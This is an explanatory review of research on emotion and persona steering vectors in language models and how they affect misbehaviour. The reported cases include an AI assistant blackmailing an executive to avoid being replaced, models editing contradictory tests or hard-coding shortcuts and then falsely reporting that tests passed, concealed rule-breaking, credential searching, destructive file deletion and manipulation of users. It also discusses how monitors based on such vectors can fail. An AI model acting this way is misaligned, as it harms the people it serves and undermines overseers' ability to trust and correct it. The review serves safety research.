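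To check that the vectors respond to more than emotional language, the researchers varied only the dose in a prompt where a user says they have taken Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

However, recognizing an emotion in a story is easy. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tried it with averaged word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that reflect which words tend to occur near each other. It reports that this crude method picked the right emotion out of 12 for 41% to 51% of stories, even though the stories never named it. Random guessing would be right about 8% of the time. The steering experiments are therefore much better evidence that the emotion vectors matter than the vectors' success at recognizing emotions is.

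### Blackmail

In the first test, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails show that another AI system is about to replace Alex and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Alex can use the affair to blackmail the executive.

Without steering, an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. The released model rarely does. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Subtracting the calm vector produced some extreme responses, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH."

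Reducing the "nervous" vector also raised the rate of blackmail, perhaps because the model hesitated less. Desperation promoted blackmail and nervousness restrained it, though both are unpleasant, so a developer couldn't make this model safer simply by suppressing unpleasant emotions.

An informal replication, *Gemotions*, ran a similar scenario on Google's Gemma 4 31B, with 100 runs per condition. The model blackmailed the executive in 82% of runs with calm added, 86% without steering, 89% with desperation added and 91% with calm subtracted. The order matches Anthropic's result, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 82% and 91% about 6% of the time. The replication is weak support at best, partly because the blackmail rate without steering was already so high that there was little room for steering to increase it.

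### Cheating on impossible tests

The second test used coding tasks that Claude couldn't complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that would add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. Claude noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work on other lists. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the shortcut passed. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

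In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) measured how steering with a related vector at several strengths affects cheating. They built this "task badness" vector from 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly. The stories contained no cheating, and the instructions for writing them prohibited emotional words.

The researchers then gave Qwen3.6-27B software tasks with contradictory tests and told it not to tamper with the tests. The honest response is to report that the task is impossible. On one task, the unsteered model cheated in 97% of runs, usually by editing the tests. The table shows the results of subtracting the vector, with strength given as a fraction of the activations' length.

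| Steering strength | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| −0.125 | 83% |
| −0.25 | 39% |
| −0.375 | 10% |
| −0.5 | 0% |

On a second task, the unsteered model cheated in 41% of runs. Adding the vector raised the rate to 75% at a strength of 0.125 and 87% at 0.25.

These rates fit the threshold calculation for human misconduct fairly well. On the first task, each of the first three steps lowers the underlying tendency to cheat by about one standard deviation, where the standard deviation is across runs of the model rather than across people.

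At the greatest strength, the model cheated in 0% of runs, but in 13 of 20 it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even just after a message that they had failed. A developer who counted only cheating would have chosen the setting at which the model gave its users false reports. At −0.25 the model still recognized that the tests contradicted each other, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer.

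Steering this strong also changes the activations far more than they change naturally. In the ten turns before Qwen cheated, the projection of its activations onto the vector rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of their length, about a tenth of the change that steering at 0.25 makes. If natural and artificial changes have equivalent effects, removing a rise of that size would lower a 41% cheating rate only to about 35%. The state may therefore explain a modest part of ordinary cheating, even though strong steering can almost eliminate it.

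The rise also predicts cheating moderately well. When one cheating run and one run without cheating were picked at random, the rise was larger in the cheating run 77% of the time. For two groups of equal size with normally distributed scores, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46, slightly higher than the correlations between personality and workplace misconduct in people. Unlike in the early persona vector tests, no prompt told the model to cheat or not to care.

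But Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues measured the rise by looking back from the turn at which the model cheated, which wouldn't be known during live monitoring. In 73% of the runs without cheating, the projection at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. In gpt-oss-20b, it was high both in runs that cheated and in runs that failed without cheating, so it didn't distinguish the two.

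### Cheating in a calm tone

When researchers at Anthropic subtracted the calm vector, Claude's cheating was easy to spot because its output included text in capitals, questions about whether it was supposed to cheat, and exclamations of joy when the tests passed. Adding the desperate vector increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning read as methodical and unemotional, so a calm tone is weak evidence that a model is behaving safely.

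Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to hide them. A developer who rewarded a calm tone could end up with more cases where the model cheats while sounding composed, which are harder to detect.

A model's words and choices can also diverge when researchers steer it towards a trait. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered Qwen2.5-7B towards forgiveness and had it play games for imaginary money. A judge model rated its responses as more forgiving, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. With a partner who had betrayed it before, the steered model wrote about rebuilding trust but favored cautious, smaller payments, so an evaluator who read only its explanations would have concluded that the steering worked.

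### Emotion or situation

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the "desperate" vector may represent a situation, such as having few options left, rather than an emotion. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would partly capture the situation. Steering with it would then work only when the situation and the emotion occur together.

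One of Peiris's examples comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a later and stronger model. Its "desperate" vector rose while it attempted an impossible proof, then fell when it settled on a trivial approach. Vectors for hope and satisfaction rose as it presented the result, which was wrong. Peiris finds this odd if the vectors represent emotions, because the model had achieved nothing, but people are often satisfied with wrong answers. Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, the output should look desperate. This isn't convincing either, since people can act out of desperation without showing it.

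Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether the situation or the model's mood matters more for cheating. Subtracting the task badness vector reduced cheating more than subtracting the desperation vector did, which suggests the situation matters more. But when they split the task badness vector into parts, subtracting the part related to mood reduced cheating the most.

In two episodes, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then covered it up. Sparse autoencoder features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but Anthropic's published analysis doesn't include emotion vectors for those episodes. If the emotion vectors' activations didn't change, a monitor based on them would miss some of the most worrying behavior. Peiris proposes measuring these activations on the same transcripts to find out.

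### States and traits

Desperation in these experiments is a temporary state rather than a trait. Anthropic found that the emotion vectors are mostly "local", meaning they track the emotion most relevant to the current or upcoming text. While Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector first became active when the model read the executive's pleading email to a colleague, and later when it weighed its own options. A monitor based on this vector could therefore raise an alarm because a user was desperate.

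The study shows that a situational state can drive serious harm, much as a change in the risk of detection can change how many people cheat. It doesn't show that a lasting trait would have the same effect. A simple calculation shows how the two are related. Let q be the share of conversations in which the state occurs, H₁ the rate of harm when it does, and H₀ the rate otherwise:

overall rate of harm = q × H₁ + (1 − q) × H₀

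Suppose a model enters a desperate state in 2% of conversations, does harm in 30% of those, and does harm in 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate of harm is 0.6% + 0.098%, or about 0.7%, and the desperate conversations account for 86% of it. A developer who tested the model only in ordinary conversations would find that it had a pleasant personality and did harm in only 0.1% of them.

Halving how often the state occurs would lower the overall rate to 0.4%. If training achieved that, it would change a trait, because the model would have a different stable tendency. Anthropic suggests similar training, such as teaching models not to associate failing tests with desperation. But the steering experiments impose the state directly, so they don't test whether such training works or whether its effect lasts.

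Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, draws on Aristotle's distinction between passing emotions and settled dispositions. Zare argues that a system has character only if it has something at stake in its own regulation, a history in which emotional episodes accumulate, and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. Emotion vectors establish none of these. Forecasting harm doesn't require such a demanding definition, but Zare's conclusion that approved outputs aren't enough to establish a disposition applies on any definition, because a disposition has to persist under changed incentives and in unfamiliar situations.

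### Calm in other situations

A developer who steered a model towards calm in every conversation would in effect give it a calm temperament. This might not make the model safer, because a second experiment suggests that steering towards calm can do harm outside the blackmail and coding tests.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic describes a study of destructive actions in coding work, such as deleting files without being asked. Researchers took real transcripts from an early version of the model, cut them off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue them under steering.

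Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, while steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less likely. The model stopped to think before acting less often under the pleasant emotions and more often under the unpleasant ones. The vectors and model differ from those in the blackmail test, but the contrast still counts against the idea that a calm, contented model is safer in general. Steering towards calm may reduce harm when a model is under pressure but increase it when the model is about to take a destructive action, such as deleting a database.

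The same experiment provides some of the best evidence for trait-level steering. Steering with persona vectors for "cautious", "perfectionist" and "analytical" also made the model deliberate more and act destructively less often. These qualities resemble conscientiousness, so the effect went in the direction that human research would suggest, unlike the loss of refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. It also agreed with the results without steering, where the vectors for such qualities were less active before destructive actions than before the model stopped to think.

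The published comparison is between steering towards each vector and steering away from it, which cancels out any damage common to both directions. But it doesn't show whether steering towards caution made the model safer than not steering it, which a developer would need to know.

Experiments on a small model also suggest that steering towards pleasant emotions can make a model less safe. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steered Qwen3-8B along three dimensions of emotion, each on a scale from −10 to 10, and tested it with harmful requests. Making it slightly more negative (−3) reduced the risk of unsafe output by 52.7% compared with a neutral state, and making it less excited (−3) reduced the risk by 21.7%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues likewise found that joy weakened Llama's refusals. These results suggest that the low excitement in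 calm reduces the risk of unsafe output, while its pleasantness increases it.

Few studies have repeated such tests on newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The model's internal activity indicates that it represents these actions as transgressive while taking them, so this recognition evidently isn't enough to stop it.

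### Effects that reverse as steering grows

Stronger steering towards a trait doesn't always push harm in the same direction, although the threshold calculation assumes it does. In the blackmail test, moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail. With stronger steering, the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. This lowered the blackmail rate but left the executive little better off.

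In one transcript, Mythos Preview had searched for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Both adding and subtracting a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching. When the researchers subtracted the feature, the model did the task by ordinary means and never considered the search. When they added it, the model called the task unsafe and refused. In other settings, adding a moderate amount of the feature increased the bad behavior, but at higher strengths the model refused instead.

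Anthropic suggests that such features represent both a forbidden action and the fact that it is bad, so that adding a little of the feature makes the model consider the action and adding a lot makes it refuse. If that is right, a developer who subtracted the feature to stop the model from considering the action could also weaken the model's representation of the action as bad.

The effect of steering on a trait can also reverse as the steering gets stronger. Sun and Zhang gave Qwen2.5-7B an imaginary $100 and let it decide how much to give away. Steering towards altruism raised the average gift from $15 to $55. Weak steering away from altruism made the model slightly more selfish, but beyond a certain strength it became more generous again. This may be because altruism and selfishness are not opposite ends of one direction, or because the strongest steering garbled the model's reasoning.

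These reversals limit how far anyone can extrapolate from a steering experiment. A developer who tests only one steering strength can't tell whether doubling that strength would double the benefit, remove it or cause harm.

### Manipulating people in conversation

The blackmail scenario involves a fictional executive and an exchange of emails. There seem to be almost no published tests that steer a model's personality and then measure whether it manipulates real users, and the closest studies each lack part of this design.

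*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested steering towards the trait of honesty. Steering raised scores on MASK, an honesty test, and reduced deception in Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors mislead the other players. It also restored honesty in a model that had become broadly misaligned. These results are encouraging and in the expected direction, but deception is close to the opposite of honesty, and the players were AI agents.

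*CogManip* (2026) measured manipulation over several turns of conversation, but changed the models' goals instead of their traits. It prompted DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 to push the user towards a particular option, prolong the conversation or increase the user's dependence. DeepSeek-V3.2 relied more on emotional control when given such goals, so, as with desperation, the situation changed the model's behavior without changing its character.

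The largest study with real people is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), which recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of changing or strengthening their view, while a comparison group read cards that favored one side. Participants then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

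One version of the prompt instructed Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. The other gave only the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of responses contained a manipulative tactic with the first version and 8.8% with the second, so the model sometimes manipulated people even without being instructed to.

Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effects on people's policy opinions or willingness to act. In finance and health, the openly manipulative version did better on some measures but not others. How often a model manipulates and how much it changes people's minds are evidently separate outcomes, so a steering study would need to measure both.

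Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in people's beliefs and behavior, while disparaging other groups and raising doubts about the user's surroundings correlated with more change in beliefs. The tactics may not have caused these differences, since the model may have appealed to guilt when a user was already resisting. But if they did, steering a model away from appeals to guilt and fear could make it nicer to talk to and no less effective at changing people's minds.
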